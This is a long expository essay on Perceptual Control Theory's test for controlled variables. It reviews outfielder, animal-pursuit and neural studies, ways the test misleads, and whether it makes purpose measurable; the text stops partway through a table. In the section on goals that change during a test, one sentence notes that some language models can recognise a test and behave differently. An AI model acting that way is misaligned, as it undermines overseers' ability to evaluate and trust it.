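A baseball outfielder chasing a fly ball is relatively easy to study because the goal is obvious and each attempt lasts only a few seconds. Researchers want to know what the fielder keeps constant on the way to the ball. Marken describes their work as a rare case of psychologists looking for controlled variables, although most of these researchers have no connection with PCT.

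### What a fielder might control

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out what a well-placed fielder sees. Suppose a ball leaves the bat at the fielder's eye level, stays up for *T* seconds and travels horizontally at a steady speed *u*, with no air resistance. At time *t* its height is *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing place is *u*(*T* − *t*). For a fielder who is standing at the landing place, the ball's angle above the horizontal, α, is given by

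tan α = *gt*/(2*u*)

so tan α rises at a steady rate. Anywhere else, it speeds up or slows down. Here is tan α for a ball that travels 80 meters in 4 seconds, as seen by three fielders who stand still:

| Seconds after the hit | Ball will land 10 m in front | Ball will land at the fielder | Ball will land 10 m behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 1.47 |

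A fielder who keeps tan α rising steadily will meet the ball, where tan α is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. If the rise slows down, the fielder should run forward, and if it speeds up, backward. When the ball comes down to eye level, its height is zero, so tan α can still be positive only if the distance is zero too. This argument doesn't require a perfect parabola, so it holds even though air resistance changes the path of a real ball.

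According to the most widely held account, fielders cancel optical acceleration, which means they run so that tan α changes at a steady rate, whatever that rate is. A fielder might instead control optical velocity by holding the rate at one preferred value. This fielder would at first back away from a ball that rose faster than that, even if it rose steadily. A third candidate, the linear optical trajectory, also covers balls hit to one side. On this account, the fielder runs so that the ball's image climbs in a straight line against the background.

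In 1995 Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser, who proposed the straight-line account, hit balls to a fielder who carried a video camera on one shoulder. Marken points out that all three candidate variables pass the test on these recordings. The balls flew on different paths, which should have disturbed all three variables, but the optical velocity stayed roughly constant, the optical acceleration stayed near zero and the image's path was nearly straight.

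### Marken's simulated fielder

Marken simulated a fielder with two control systems to find out what controlling optical velocity would look like. One system moves the fielder forward or backward to keep the ball's image rising at a fixed rate, and the other moves the fielder left or right to stop the image from drifting sideways. He gave the fielder a delay of a tenth of a second, about 2 percent random noise in its perceptions and a top speed of 6 meters a second.

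The simulated fielder ran in curved paths like those of real fielders, and sometimes backed up before coming forward. The ball's image also followed a nearly straight line, although nothing in the simulation represented a line. The straight lines in the 1995 recordings could therefore be a side effect of controlling something else.

The simulation matches real fielders only qualitatively. Marken chose the reference value for the image's rate of rise because it gave the most realistic paths, and this value partly determines how far the simulated fielder backs up.

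A dispute in 2002 showed how hard it is to identify a controlled variable from recordings. Shaffer and McBeath plotted the path of the ball's image for balls that flew over the fielder's head. The path stayed straight for most of the flight, so they concluded that fielders control its straightness. Peter McLeod, Nick Reed and Zoltan Dienes plotted tan α for the same balls. It rose at an increasing rate, as expected for a ball that will land behind the fielder, and they concluded that fielders use its acceleration. Marken replied in 2005 with a simulated fielder that controls neither variable but produces plots resembling those from both groups. Because running changes what the fielder sees, researchers cannot tell from the shape of the image's path which of its features the fielder is trying to preserve.

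Marken then ran the test on his simulation by pushing the ball left and right in flight, as a strong, shifting wind would. The disturbance correlated .98 with the sideways movement of the image's path, so the simulation was not keeping the path straight. The disturbance correlated only −.01 with the image's sideways distance from the fielder's line of gaze, which the simulation did control. The test gave the right answer, but Marken already knew that answer, and the disturbance was too large for a real ball. He suggested using virtual reality to run the test on people.

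### Chasing targets that swerve

Frisbees change course in midair, so an experimenter doesn't need to disturb their flight. In 2004 Shaffer and colleagues found that a Frisbee's image, as seen by the dog chasing it, moved along two straight lines in succession, or three in one case. Marken, in *The Frisbee Catching Simulation*, reports that his baseball model produces similar image paths. The straight-line account becomes harder to refute with each line segment it allows, because enough short segments can approximate any curve.

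Shaffer and Marken, who favored different accounts, then worked together with colleagues on *Chasin' choppers* (2013). They had people chase toy helicopters, whose unpredictable flight affected the three candidate variables differently. They compared the tracked positions of the pursuer and the helicopter with the predictions of a model for each candidate. The results ruled out optical acceleration. The optical velocity model best predicted where people ran, while a model with several straight segments best matched the path of the helicopter's image. The researchers did not choose between these two models.

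The running data probably deserve more weight, because a line that can bend when the helicopter turns will fit many image paths. But people may chase a swerving helicopter differently from a ball that moves only under gravity and air resistance, so the experiment does not rule out optical acceleration as the controlled variable for fly balls.

Supporters of the acceleration account also have evidence. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* (2012) cites several studies in which fielders adjusted their running speed to keep optical acceleration close to zero. These studies don't count against the optical velocity account, because a fielder who holds optical velocity constant also keeps optical acceleration at zero. The same article cites an experiment in which people judged whether virtual balls would pass in front of them or behind them, and their response times suggested that they used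 acceleration. This is better evidence that people can perceive acceleration, but they might use one cue for judging and another for running. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that people do not use optical acceleration to judge whether they can reach a ball, even though the dominant explanation of how they run is that they cancel it.

All three accounts also assume that fielders need to keep watching the ball. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* (2014) notes that little research had examined this assumption. Some researchers think that fielders look at the ball early, predict where it will land, run there and wait. Hiding the ball partway through its flight, which would be step 8 of the test, could help decide between these views.

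The closest anyone has come to that step is in a study of a different kind of chase. *Blind(fold)ed by Science*, a news release from Ohio State University, reports Shaffer's finding that blindfolded people intercepted a running ball carrier in the same way as people who could see, by keeping a constant angle between their own heading and the target. On a strict reading of step 8, this means sight was the wrong sensor. More likely, people were controlling the direction of the runner, which they can perceive by ear as well as by eye.

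### A challenge from changed gravity

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, argue that fielders do predict where the ball will land, and keep updating the prediction as they run. Their model combines what the fielder sees with two facts the fielder already knows, the ball's size and the strength of gravity. At launch, the model's estimate of the flight time is

*T* = 2*sω*/(*gθ*)

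where *s* is the ball's diameter, *θ* is the angle it takes up in the fielder's view and *ω* is the rate at which its angle above the horizontal increases. If gravity were 10 percent stronger than the fielder assumed, the estimate would be 10 percent too long.

The researchers analyzed data from 11 of the 12 people they tested. Each person chased 900 virtual soccer balls while wearing a headset. The simulated gravity was normal, 10 percent weaker or 10 percent stronger. Under stronger gravity, people's paths took them farther from the ball, as the predictive model implied. A model that canceled optical acceleration did not reproduce these paths, even after the researchers added adjustable parameters.

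The predictive model fits the running paths best if people gave normal gravity a weight of 0.19 and the simulated gravity the rest. But when people pressed a button to show when they thought the ball would come down, their errors suggested a weight of about 0.5. Aguado and López-Moliner point out that the ball had disappeared by then, so people may have relied more on what they already knew. This is plausible, but the model then needs a different weight for each task.

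Aguado and López-Moliner did not test a model that controls optical velocity, which might also explain why people moved away from the ball. In this experiment, tan α for a typical ball starts rising at 0.43 per second under normal gravity and at 0.47 under the stronger gravity. Someone trying to keep it rising at 0.43 would back away. However, longer flights should also make people back away, because the ball rises faster at first, and Aguado and López-Moliner concluded that gravity mattered much more than the ball's initial vertical speed. That counts against this explanation, but only fitting the model to the data would settle it.

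The review *Computational elements of natural vision* (2025) raises the question of why different rules seem to describe catching in different experiments, and how people would decide when to switch between them. It points to a model that treats catching as optimal feedback control, in which the fielder chooses the best action given uncertain information. If such a model is right, fielders may not control any one optical variable in all conditions.

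### Rats and crickets that guard their food

When a rat has food, another rat will often try to steal it, and the owner swerves away. Earlier researchers thought the owner chose how far to turn based on the type of food and the identity of the robber. In 2011, Heather Bell and Sergio Pellis proposed that the owner instead controls the distance between its nose and the robber's.

Bell and Pellis filmed seven male rats in a clear cylinder 40 centimeters across. Each rat guarded two kinds of food, one slower to eat than the other, from a larger and a smaller cagemate. They analyzed 36 dodges per rat (34 for one rat). The angle the cagemate moved through correlated .45 with the angle the food's owner moved through, but only −.06 with the distance between the two rats. The distance also varied less than the owner's angle. Its standard deviation averaged 31 percent of the mean, compared with 41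 percent for the angle.

The pattern resembles that in Powers's tracking experiments, but .45 is far below the .99 that was normal there. Bell and Pellis also used the robber's own movements as the disturbance and did not calculate how much the distance would have varied if the owner had stayed still. Without that prediction, the near-zero correlation could also mean that the robber's angle has little effect on the distance.

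Comparing the percentages has a similar problem, since they depend on where the researcher measures from. Measuring between the rats' necks instead of their noses would usually make the average distance longer, so the same variation would be a smaller percentage of it.

Bell and Pellis reported that the pattern of correlations held for every rat, but they required only that the first correlation be stronger than the second. For one rat, the two were .22 and −.21, which are practically equal in strength. With 36 dodges, a correlation has to be about .33 to be statistically significant, and the correlation between the animals' angles was weaker than this for two of the seven rats.

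Bell later tried a step that most researchers leave out, blocking the animal's senses. Shaving off the owners' whiskers made no detectable difference, probably because the rats could still see the robber. This shows the problem of spare sensors, since blocking touch alone would have made it seem irrelevant. When she disrupted their vision as well, they still kept a distance, but a smaller one, perhaps by using hearing, smell or whatever sight and touch remained. By Powers's rules, the result is still "not proven", although the smaller distance suggests that the blocked senses normally contribute.

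The same group's *How is a cricket like a rat?* (2012) tested pairs of female field crickets in which one cricket had a food pellet. The distance between the crickets again varied less than their movements and did not correlate significantly with the robber's movement. The result is interesting because some biologists had argued that insects' nervous systems are too simple to correct a movement once it has begun.

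Bell also simulated an owner whose only rule was to move at random whenever the robber came too close, until the robber was far enough away. The simulated owner pivoted away from robbers in front and ran from robbers behind, as the crickets did. The rule is therefore enough to produce the behavior, but the simulation calculated distances by trigonometry, so it doesn't show what the animals sense.

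### Neural signals in mice

Henry Yin's laboratory at Duke University has looked for the signals of control systems inside the brain. In an experiment published in 2014, mice stood on a raised platform that tilted from side to side while electrodes recorded from the substantia nigra, a midbrain region involved in movement. Some neurons fired faster when the mouse tilted left and slower when it tilted right, and others did the opposite. In a 2015 study, most of the recorded neurons had firing rates that followed the position of the mouse's head, either from side to side or up and down. Yin has proposed that this region's output supplies reference signals to lower systems that control the body's position.

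Good control makes this proposal hard to check. If the head closely follows its reference, the reference signal, the perceptual signal and the actual position all change together, so a neuron that matches one matches all three. An unexpected tilt can help to separate them, because it changes the position and its perception before the mouse has corrected its posture. A neuron that responds at once is more likely to carry a perception or an error than a fixed reference. (A higher system could also be changing the reference in response to the tilt.)

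Even with these recordings, researchers still need to block the sensor, for example by interfering with the mouse's sense of balance to see whether it stops correcting for the tilt. To test whether a signal is a reference, they could change the neurons' firing directly and then push the mouse. If the mouse defended a new posture, that would be much stronger evidence than a matching signal.

### How strong the evidence is

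None of these studies of people and animals completed all nine steps. Most of them lack a prediction of what would happen without control, or a search for the sensor:

| Study | Disturbance | Prediction without control (step 3) | Blocking the sensor (step 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed fly balls | Different ball paths | Assumed, not calculated | No |
| Toy helicopters | Unpredictable flight | No, compared models of control | No |
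| Blindfolded pursuit | The runner's movements | None reported | Sight only, and pursuit continued |
| Virtual fly balls | Changed gravity and ball size | No, compared two models of pursuit | Only for the last tenth of the flight |
| Rats | The robber's movements | No | Touch and sight impaired, and some control continued |
| Crickets | The robber's movements | No | No |
| Mice | Tilting platform | No | No |

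Much of the favorable evidence comes from people committed to PCT. Marken devised the optical velocity model and coauthored the study that supports it. In his foreword to Marken's 2014 collection, Yin predicts that its methods will become standard in psychology. The psychologist Warren Mansell, who praises the same book in its opening pages, coauthored Parker and colleagues' 2020 systematic review of tracking studies.

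That review found 13 studies with 53 participants. It concluded that people track toward their own reference values and act against disturbances, but noted that researchers had tested the model in a limited range of conditions. The review included only studies that had simulated tracking with a PCT model, so it provides little evidence about how well other theories would explain the same behavior.

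Researchers outside PCT support the more general claim that fielders continuously adjust their running to keep some visual quantity steady, and many of them reached this view without using Powers's theory. The specific variable that Marken proposes has much less support.

Runkel, an advocate of PCT, answers the worry about small samples in his foreword to Marken's 2001 collection by pointing out that Marken collects thousands of data points from each person, whereas many psychology experiments collect one or two. Fitting a model to one person at a time also avoids mistakes that come from averaging across people. Mansell and Huddy give the example of self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability. People with more self-efficacy tend to perform better than others, but studies that follow the same people over time have found that a rise in a person's self-efficacy can go with a drop in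 their performance.

Results from a few individuals can answer well whether a particular person controls a particular variable, but they do not show how common that control is. Even if all seven rats had clearly controlled their distance from the robber, the proportion of rats that do so could be as low as 65 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For the two people in Marken's experiment on distance and angle, the corresponding figure is 22 percent.

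Studying individuals also requires enough data from each one. A tracking task can easily provide this, but 36 dodges were too few for a clear result for every rat. Marken allows that different fielders may control different variables. That may be true, but it makes it easy to explain away a fielder who does not fit the model. A researcher can guard against this by identifying the variable from some of a fielder's catches and then predicting the rest. Aguado and López-Moliner's virtual-reality experiment, with 900 balls per person, has enough data to try this with the optical velocity model.

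## How the test gives wrong answers

Most of the animal and fielder studies left out steps that guard against false positives, in which the experimenter finds control that isn't there. The test can also give false negatives, because a system can pursue a goal and still let a disturbance have its full effect.

### Marbles and nails

Suppose a marble lies in a bowl whose curve has a radius of 10 centimeters, and someone pushes it sideways with a steady force equal to a tenth of its weight. On a flat table, this push would roll the marble about 35 centimeters in the first second. In the bowl, the marble settles about 1 centimeter from the center, where the slope balances the push.

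An experimenter who overlooked the bowl would find that pushing the marble had a much smaller effect than predicted. They would also find systematic opposition, because gravity pulls the marble back more strongly along the slope as the push increases. The marble could therefore pass the first six of Powers's nine steps.

Measuring stability more precisely doesn't distinguish a control system from a passive object. A spring obeys the same steady-state equation as a simple control loop, with a ratio of stiffnesses in place of the loop gain. If a rod makes a statue 31 times as hard to tilt, each push tilts it 1/31 as far, just as if a control system with a gain of 30 were holding it up. A passive object can even score higher on stability than a person who is controlling something, as a nail in a wall would against every participant in a tracking experiment.

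In a mailing-list discussion, Powers (1992) defended a rule of thumb that control systems have loop gains of at least 5. The rule excludes weakly stable objects but not nails. His correspondent objected that it would also exclude most control systems in living things. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Powers' Definition of Control* points out that Powers's scheme has no sharp lines between cases of control, so any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

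A correct prediction would end the test at step 5, as with the statue's iron rod. But a correct prediction requires knowing about every passive influence on the variable, which is hard with an unfamiliar system.

A steady push can help distinguish control from passive resistance. Kennaway notes that a ball in a bowl stays displaced in proportion to the push, whereas a control system whose output keeps changing until the error is gone brings the variable all the way back. But a lasting displacement doesn't rule out control, because a simple proportional control system also leaves some error. And a nail may move too little to measure, so its position can look controlled.

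Kennaway excludes nails by requiring that a control system draw on a source of energy. The requirement also excludes the marble, but not a table-tennis ball hovering above a hair dryer. The ball returns to the middle of the airstream after a nudge and falls when the dryer stops. It therefore depends on an energy source, but nothing senses its position.

*Abnormal Physics* (Powers, 1993) lists things that control systems do against the ordinary course of physics. A broomstick stays balanced on its end, people lean into a gale, and a marble stays halfway up the side of a bowl because someone keeps moving the bowl. A variable that stays in a state it would normally leave is a good candidate for the test, but it may not be controlled. A spinning top also stays upright on its point, with no control system keeping it there.

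The best check is to look for a sensor. In a control system, the experimenter can interfere with the sensing without affecting the means of action. This is impossible with the marble, because the same slope produces the force and makes it depend on the marble's position.

The experimenter can also falsify the sensor's reading instead of blocking it. In an exchange with Hans Blom, a designer of control systems, Powers mentions that a thermostat whose sensor drifts out of calibration will hold the room at a different temperature (Blom, Powers and colleagues, 1993, in *Closed Loop*). If an experimenter makes the sensor read 2 degrees too high, the thermostat should hold the room 2 degrees cooler and still counteract disturbances. This result is stronger evidence than a loss of control, because many kinds of damage can end control but few would shift the temperature by a predicted amount.

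### Variables that are stable as a by-product

A real control system can also make the wrong variable look controlled. For example, a participant who keeps two cursors level with each other partly steadies each one. In the same way, a thermostat in a hallway steadies the temperature of the bedroom next to it. When the weather turns cold, both rooms stay warm. But if someone opens the bedroom window and shuts the door, the bedroom gets cold and stays cold. A variable steadied in this way is protected only from disturbances that also affect the variable the system controls, so the experimenter should find a disturbance that affects the suspected variable alone.

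Flach's *Control with an Eye for Perception* describes a simulated flight experiment in which people tried to hold a constant altitude over ground marked with lines. Three separate disturbances pushed them up and down, forward and back, and from side to side. Each disturbance was a sum of sine waves at frequencies the other two didn't use, so the researchers could tell from the frequencies in people's control movements which disturbance they were reacting to.

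The forward-and-back disturbance did not change the altitude, but it changed how the lines running across the direction of travel looked. People adjusted their altitude in response, more than they did for the sideways disturbance. They were probably controlling some aspect of how those lines looked, which kept their altitude steady as long as nothing else affected the view.

Blom held that one of an organism's most important goals is to avoid serious damage to itself. Powers replied that organisms control specific variables, and that survival may result from this without being a goal. He thought an animal that keeps itself fed, warm and away from predators would look as if it were controlling its survival.

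A threat that disturbs none of those specific variables could help settle the matter. Blom mentions, for a different purpose, that people stayed away from Chernobyl because of what they read in the newspaper. They could not feel the radiation, so hunger, cold or pain cannot explain their behavior. Some people therefore seem to control something like their own safety as they understand it, although we can infer little about animals from this.

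### Several controllers at once

Two control systems can act on the same variable with different reference values. In an example from Blom and colleagues, someone sets a room's heater to 22 degrees and its air conditioner to 20. Suppose each has a gain of 10 and the room would be at 21 degrees with both off. With both on, it also settles at 21, because the heater's 10 degrees of warming cancel the air conditioner's 10 degrees of cooling.

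The room passes the test because a change in the weather that would have warmed it by 5 degrees warms it by only a quarter of a degree. But an experimenter who took the current temperature as the reference value would report 21 degrees, which nobody chose. A clue to the mistake is that the heater and air conditioner both work hard even when there is no disturbance to oppose. Switching off only the air conditioner lets the room rise to 21.9 degrees, and switching off only the heater lets it fall to 20.1, which reveals each machine's setting.

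Conflict can also hide control. If each machine can change the temperature by at most 5 degrees, both run at full power whenever the room is between 20.5 and 21.5. Neither can increase its output to oppose a disturbance, so the temperature drifts through that range as if nothing controlled it. Powers describes this loss of range as a harmful effect of conflict within a person, and says much of psychotherapy aims to resolve such conflicts.

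With the settings swapped, the heater comes on below 20 degrees and the air conditioner above 22. The temperature again drifts freely, this time between 20 and 22, because both machines are off. An observer might not be able to tell this tolerance from conflict using the temperature record alone, but could by checking the electricity meter.

Control systems can also share several variables without conflict. *PCT and Engineering Control Theory* (Powers, 2003) describes a simulation in which each system senses a different weighted sum of the same environmental variables and acts on all of them. Each system keeps its sum near its own reference value, but an observer who sees only the environmental variables cannot tell what any system controls.

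The test can pass variables that no system controls. If one system keeps *x* + *y* at 10 and another keeps *x* − *y* at 2, then *x* stays at 6 and *y* at 4. Every combination of the two, including 2*x* + *y*, is then stable and would pass a test based on disturbances, although the systems control only the sum and the difference. To find out which combinations are controlled, the experimenter could disable one system or wait for a reference value to change. If the first system's reference value rises to 12, *x* becomes 7 and *y* becomes 5, while their difference stays at 2.

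### Too strong, too fast or too small a push

The test can miss a controlled variable if the disturbance is too strong for the system to oppose. Powers gives the example of an airline passenger whose plane is hijacked and diverted to another city. The passenger can do nothing until the plane lands, and then looks for another way to reach the original destination. An experimenter who watched only the flight would conclude that the passenger didn't care where the plane went. Kennaway warns that overwhelming a control system puts it in an unusual state, which may reveal little about how it normally works. It is better to use a weaker disturbance or, if that is impossible, to keep watching until the system can act again.

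Some systems run at their limit on purpose. Blom describes the fastest trip to Mars, in which a spaceship accelerates at full thrust to the midpoint, turns around and brakes at full thrust. The output is constant for most of the journey, so an observer may think nothing is under control. A push toward Mars early in the trip would not change the thrust, but it should make the ship turn around sooner. The experimenter therefore has to measure when the output switches as well as how large it is.

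Speed limits are unavoidable because a high-gain feedback loop becomes unstable if its corrections arrive too late. Flach explains that, as disturbances get faster, the gain must fall below 1 before the loop's delays reach half a cycle of the disturbance. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the gain must fall below 1 by 2.5 cycles a second, so the loop leaves faster disturbances largely unopposed.

Some systems take hours or months to respond. A system that removes half of any error in a day would remove less than 3 percent of it in the first hour, and an experimenter could easily overlook so small a change. According to Flach, people controlling slow processes also tend to act in separate steps instead of adjusting continuously, so a long period of inaction may come just before a large correction. A disturbance made of slow, medium and fast components can show which of them, if any, the system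 opposes.

A system with a limited output opposes small disturbances but gives way to large ones, while a tolerant system ignores small disturbances and opposes large ones. An experimenter who uses only one size of disturbance could miss either kind of control, so it makes sense to start small and increase the size in steps.

Many systems resist change in only one direction. GoldSim's *Defining a Target that Represents an Upper or Lower Limit*, a help page for simulation software, describes feedback control that acts only as a variable approaches a limit from one side. For example, a pump may keep a tank from running dry but do nothing to stop it from filling up. Averaging over disturbances in both directions would make this control look weak, so the experimenter should analyze each direction separately.

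Blom thought that PCT needed "negative reference levels" for things people avoid. Powers answered that a reference value of zero would do, as when someone wants to perceive no loose tiger. He added that a small image of the tiger would be a better goal, because the person could then keep track of it. If the tiger disappears behind a bush, someone who wants to see no tiger can relax, but someone who wants to see a small, distant one should start looking for it.

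### A goal that changes during the test

If a system's reference value changes during the test, the controlled variable moves too, as the cursor did when people moved it in a rhythm. Kennaway simulated a control system whose reference varied as much as the disturbance did. The correlation between output and disturbance was only −.72, so the output opposed the disturbance much less clearly than experimenters look for. But the controlled variable had almost no correlation with the disturbance (−.03) and followed the reference almost perfectly.

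If a disturbance causes the system to change its goal, the variable follows the disturbance. For example, a driver who meets a strong headwind may decide that there is no hurry and slow down. To find out whether the wind overpowered the car or the driver changed goals, the experimenter can wait for the wind to drop. A driver with the old goal will return to the old speed, while one with a new goal will hold the new speed against small disturbances. Some language models raise a related problem, because they can recognize a test and behave differently.

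### Maximizers

A system might make money as fast as it can, at 10 a day. The experimenter suspects that it controls its total wealth and gives it 50. The system doesn't spend the gift or slow down, so it ends up exactly 50 richer than it would have been. The experimenter then takes 50 away. The system is already working at its top rate and can't make up the loss, so it ends up exactly 50 poorer. Each disturbance has its full predicted effect, so the test ends at step 5 with no control system found, and a system that spends all its time making money looks less purposeful than the marble in the bowl.

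A defender of PCT can reply that the system has a reference value far out of reach, such as a million. The error is then so large that the output stays at its maximum before and after the gift. This fits the observations, but so does any other reference value well above the system's present wealth. If the system keeps working at full speed after receiving two million, its reference was not one million. It might still be ten million, and no series of gifts can rule out every higher value.

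Blom raised a similar objection about a high jumper who wants to jump as high as possible. He asked how anyone could know that the jumper follows a reference signal when jumping higher than ever before. He rejected an "imagined" reference as the answer because nobody could prove or refute it.

Powers doubted that jumpers usually try for the maximum. He thought they mostly want to clear the bar and save their strength. Champion pole vaulters, for example, don't clear a 15-foot bar by five feet. This is easy to test by moving the bar. A jumper who controls the clearance will jump higher when the bar goes up, while one who wants the greatest possible height will jump just as high over a low bar as over a high one. Blom answered that his jumper was training to set a world record, and Powers agreed that some people might have that goal.

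For jumpers, Powers recommended a reference just above what the greatest effort can achieve. He said that a reference of a kilometer would create an error so large that it would saturate the jumper's output and destroy control. This counts against the reply that the money-maker has an unreachable reference. By Powers's account, a system with saturated output is no longer controlling the variable, so the test correctly finds no control of total wealth, and the answer is wrong only if someone takes "no control" to mean "no goal".

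An experimenter can distinguish a maximizer from a system whose reference is slightly higher than it can reach. Suppose a system controls its daily income with a reference of 11 but can earn at most 10. If the experimenter gives it an extra 2 a day unconditionally, it should cut its own earnings to 9, while a maximizer would go on earning 10.

Changing the opportunities to earn gives further evidence. This table shows the total daily income, assuming that the loop gain is high:

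| Experimenter's change | Works as before, whatever happens | Reference of 11 a day | Maximizer, or reference far out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Present job now pays 6, another pays 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Unconditional extra 2 a day | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| New job pays up to 14 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

The maximizer opposes the pay cut by changing jobs, so its income falls by 1 instead of 4. It doesn't oppose the extra income, and it takes a better job as soon as one appears. The test can confirm this one-way opposition if the experimenter disturbs the income and leaves the system another way to earn. Hiding what the jobs pay should then end the opposition, as step 8 requires. The last column has two labels because a maximizer and a system with an unreachable reference behave the same way within the range that the experimenter can explore.

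Moving the best option away from the system's limit also helps. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad explain that an industrial plant makes the most profit at full capacity when its product's price is high, but that changes in prices or operating conditions can change which limits matter. At full capacity, a plant that maximizes profit looks the same as one that always runs at its maximum rate.

Suppose the money-maker does 10 units of work a day and earns 1 for each. The experimenter introduces a daily fee equal to a tenth of the square of the number of units. Doing 10 units now incurs a fee of 10, which leaves nothing. The system can keep the most, 2.5, by doing 5 units and paying a fee of 2.5. If it maximizes what it keeps, it should cut its work to 5 units and adjust again whenever the fee changes, while a machine stuck at full speed would still do 10.

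When the best option lies between the extremes, the ordinary test works too. If someone forces the system to do seven units for a while, it should go back to five when it can. Powers accepted that people control some things this way, as when they tune a radio or focus a lens. They can't tell from the size of the error which way to turn the knob, so they have to try both. He considered such control uncommon and "not very tight", so an experimenter should expect slower and less exact corrections than in a tracking task.

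### Compensation by prediction

A system can also cancel a disturbance without sensing the variable it stabilizes. Flach notes that people who track a single, regular sine wave can learn the pattern and keep tracking closely with their eyes shut, at least for a short time. The variable stays steady and the output mirrors the disturbance, so the results up to step 6 look like feedback control.

Engineers often choose this method. According to Blom, they prefer to avoid feedback where they can, because a system without feedback cannot become unstable. But the method works only if the equipment doesn't change and nothing significant disturbs it.

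Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, explains why a boiler attendant could not keep the steam pressure constant by predicting changes in it. The pressure may fall because someone in another building starts a machine, because the fuel contains less energy, or because a drop in voltage slows the furnace's blower. The attendant cannot see any of these causes and so cannot plan for them.

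An experimenter can expose prediction by changing the disturbance without warning. Suppose a cursor's disturbance has been a sine wave with a height of 10 units, and the experimenter switches it off. A person who relies on feedback will stop moving the handle, and the cursor will stay almost still. If the person is relying on memory instead, they will keep canceling a disturbance that no longer exists, and the cursor will start to swing by 10 units. The experimenter can also add an unannounced steady push. Feedback brings the cursor back after a short delay, but prediction leaves it off center for as long as the push lasts.

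Some systems measure the disturbance and calculate how to offset it, as a statue with pressure pads might. To detect such a system, the experimenter needs to push the variable in a way the system doesn't monitor. Small measurement errors can also add up. If a ship's computer offsets the current but misjudges the current's speed by 0.1 meters a second, the ship will drift 360 meters in an hour unless something senses its position.

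People usually combine prediction with feedback. In a model Flach describes, a practiced operator predicts regular patterns, and a feedback loop corrects whatever the predictions miss. After an unexpected disturbance, the operator would make a larger error than usual and then recover. Timing helps show that someone is using both methods, because feedback corrections always lag behind the disturbance, while predictive responses can be on time or early.

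A system that fails the surprise test may still have a goal. The person tracking with closed eyes still intends to keep the cursor in place, and would be annoyed to open them and find it elsewhere. If the experimenter changes the pattern, and the person practices with open eyes and then matches the new pattern with closed eyes, feedback is correcting the person's predictions from one run to the next. This feedback loop is too slow to show up in a one-minute run.

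## Whether the test makes purpose an objective property

A system can have a goal and still fail the test, but Powers held that systems that pass do have purposes in the ordinary sense of the word, and that an experimenter can find out what those purposes are. The foreword to Marken's 2014 collection goes further and describes psychology as a science of purpose as rigorous as physics and chemistry.

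### Powers's argument

"On Purpose" (1986), an essay in Powers's 1989 collection, criticizes scientists who studied behavior for deciding that purposes don't exist instead of finding out how they work. One of its examples is a brooding bird that someone has taken off its nest. The bird struggles toward the nest in whatever direction it lies, so its movements vary but all serve the same result.

Together with the 1978 article, the essay gives this argument:

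1. A control system has a reference signal, which specifies the state in which the system keeps its input.
2. In an organism, this signal is what people call a purpose.
3. Outsiders cannot see the signal, but they can see that the organism prefers one state of its input and restores it after a disturbance.
4. The test finds the preferred state.

If the argument works, purpose can be measured in the same way as electrical resistance. Resistance can't be seen either, but anyone can calculate it by applying a voltage and measuring the current.

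No experiment could establish the second step, because it is a proposal about what the word "purpose" refers to. In the 1978 article, Powers simply writes that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose". Physicists did something similar when they identified the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its molecules' motion. Such a proposal succeeds if it explains what people already knew. This one explains how a purpose can exist before the result it aims at, and why people reach the same end by different means.

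The fourth step establishes slightly less than the argument needs. The test finds a reference value, but a system can have a reference value without a reference signal. Powers describes a machine whose designer connected the sensor straight to the motor. The machine brings the sensed quantity to zero and keeps it there, so it would pass the test even though it has no reference signal. The measurement can therefore be correct even if PCT is wrong about what happens inside an organism.

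An experimenter can also define the reference value without mentioning purposes, as the input at which the output would be zero. In a simple loop with a gain of 4 and a reference value of 20, a disturbance of 10 raises the input from 16 to 18 and cuts the output from 16 to 8. A straight line through these two points reaches zero output at an input of 20, the reference value. Powers's 1978 analysis likewise treated the organism only as a link between physical quantities, and allowed for a constant in that link that could change over time. He wrote that this constant would become the observable evidence of an inner purpose.

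A spring has a similar constant, since its pull is zero at its rest length, but nobody thinks a spring has a purpose. The difference between a spring and a control system is in how the constant changes. In a 1988 paper, Powers describes a motor-driven gun barrel that feels as rigid as if it were cast in concrete. The barrel falls if the power goes off. While the power is on, the operator can swing it by turning a knob with two fingers, because the knob changes the reference signal and the motor does the work. To shift the resting point of a stiff spring under load, someone has to move whatever the spring is attached to, against the spring's full force.

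### The 1943 definition

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow looked for purpose in feedback before Powers did. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they tried to make the idea of purpose respectable again, and the essay became one of the founding texts of cybernetics. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

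"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behavior, in which the object itself supplies the energy, purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. The paper argues that a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful by this standard, but a roulette wheel, a clock and a gun are not.

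Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that the definition of purposeful behavior is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but they defend the concept of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions, and they regard this purpose as a physiological fact. They say that an experimenter who electrically stimulates the motor areas of the brain triggers a movement but not a purpose.

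The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition let in far too much. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he notes that a perfectly static object "behaves" by this account if other objects move around it. The essay also does not define "correlation", so he takes the word in its usual sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. One of his everyday examples is the hands of a clock, a machine that the definition was supposed to exclude. Rosenblueth and Wiener reply in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seems to object to almost everything in the essay.

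The test supplies the operation that the 1943 definition lacks. Here is how it sorts Taylor's two cases and the machines from the original essay:

| Case | What the experimenter does | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
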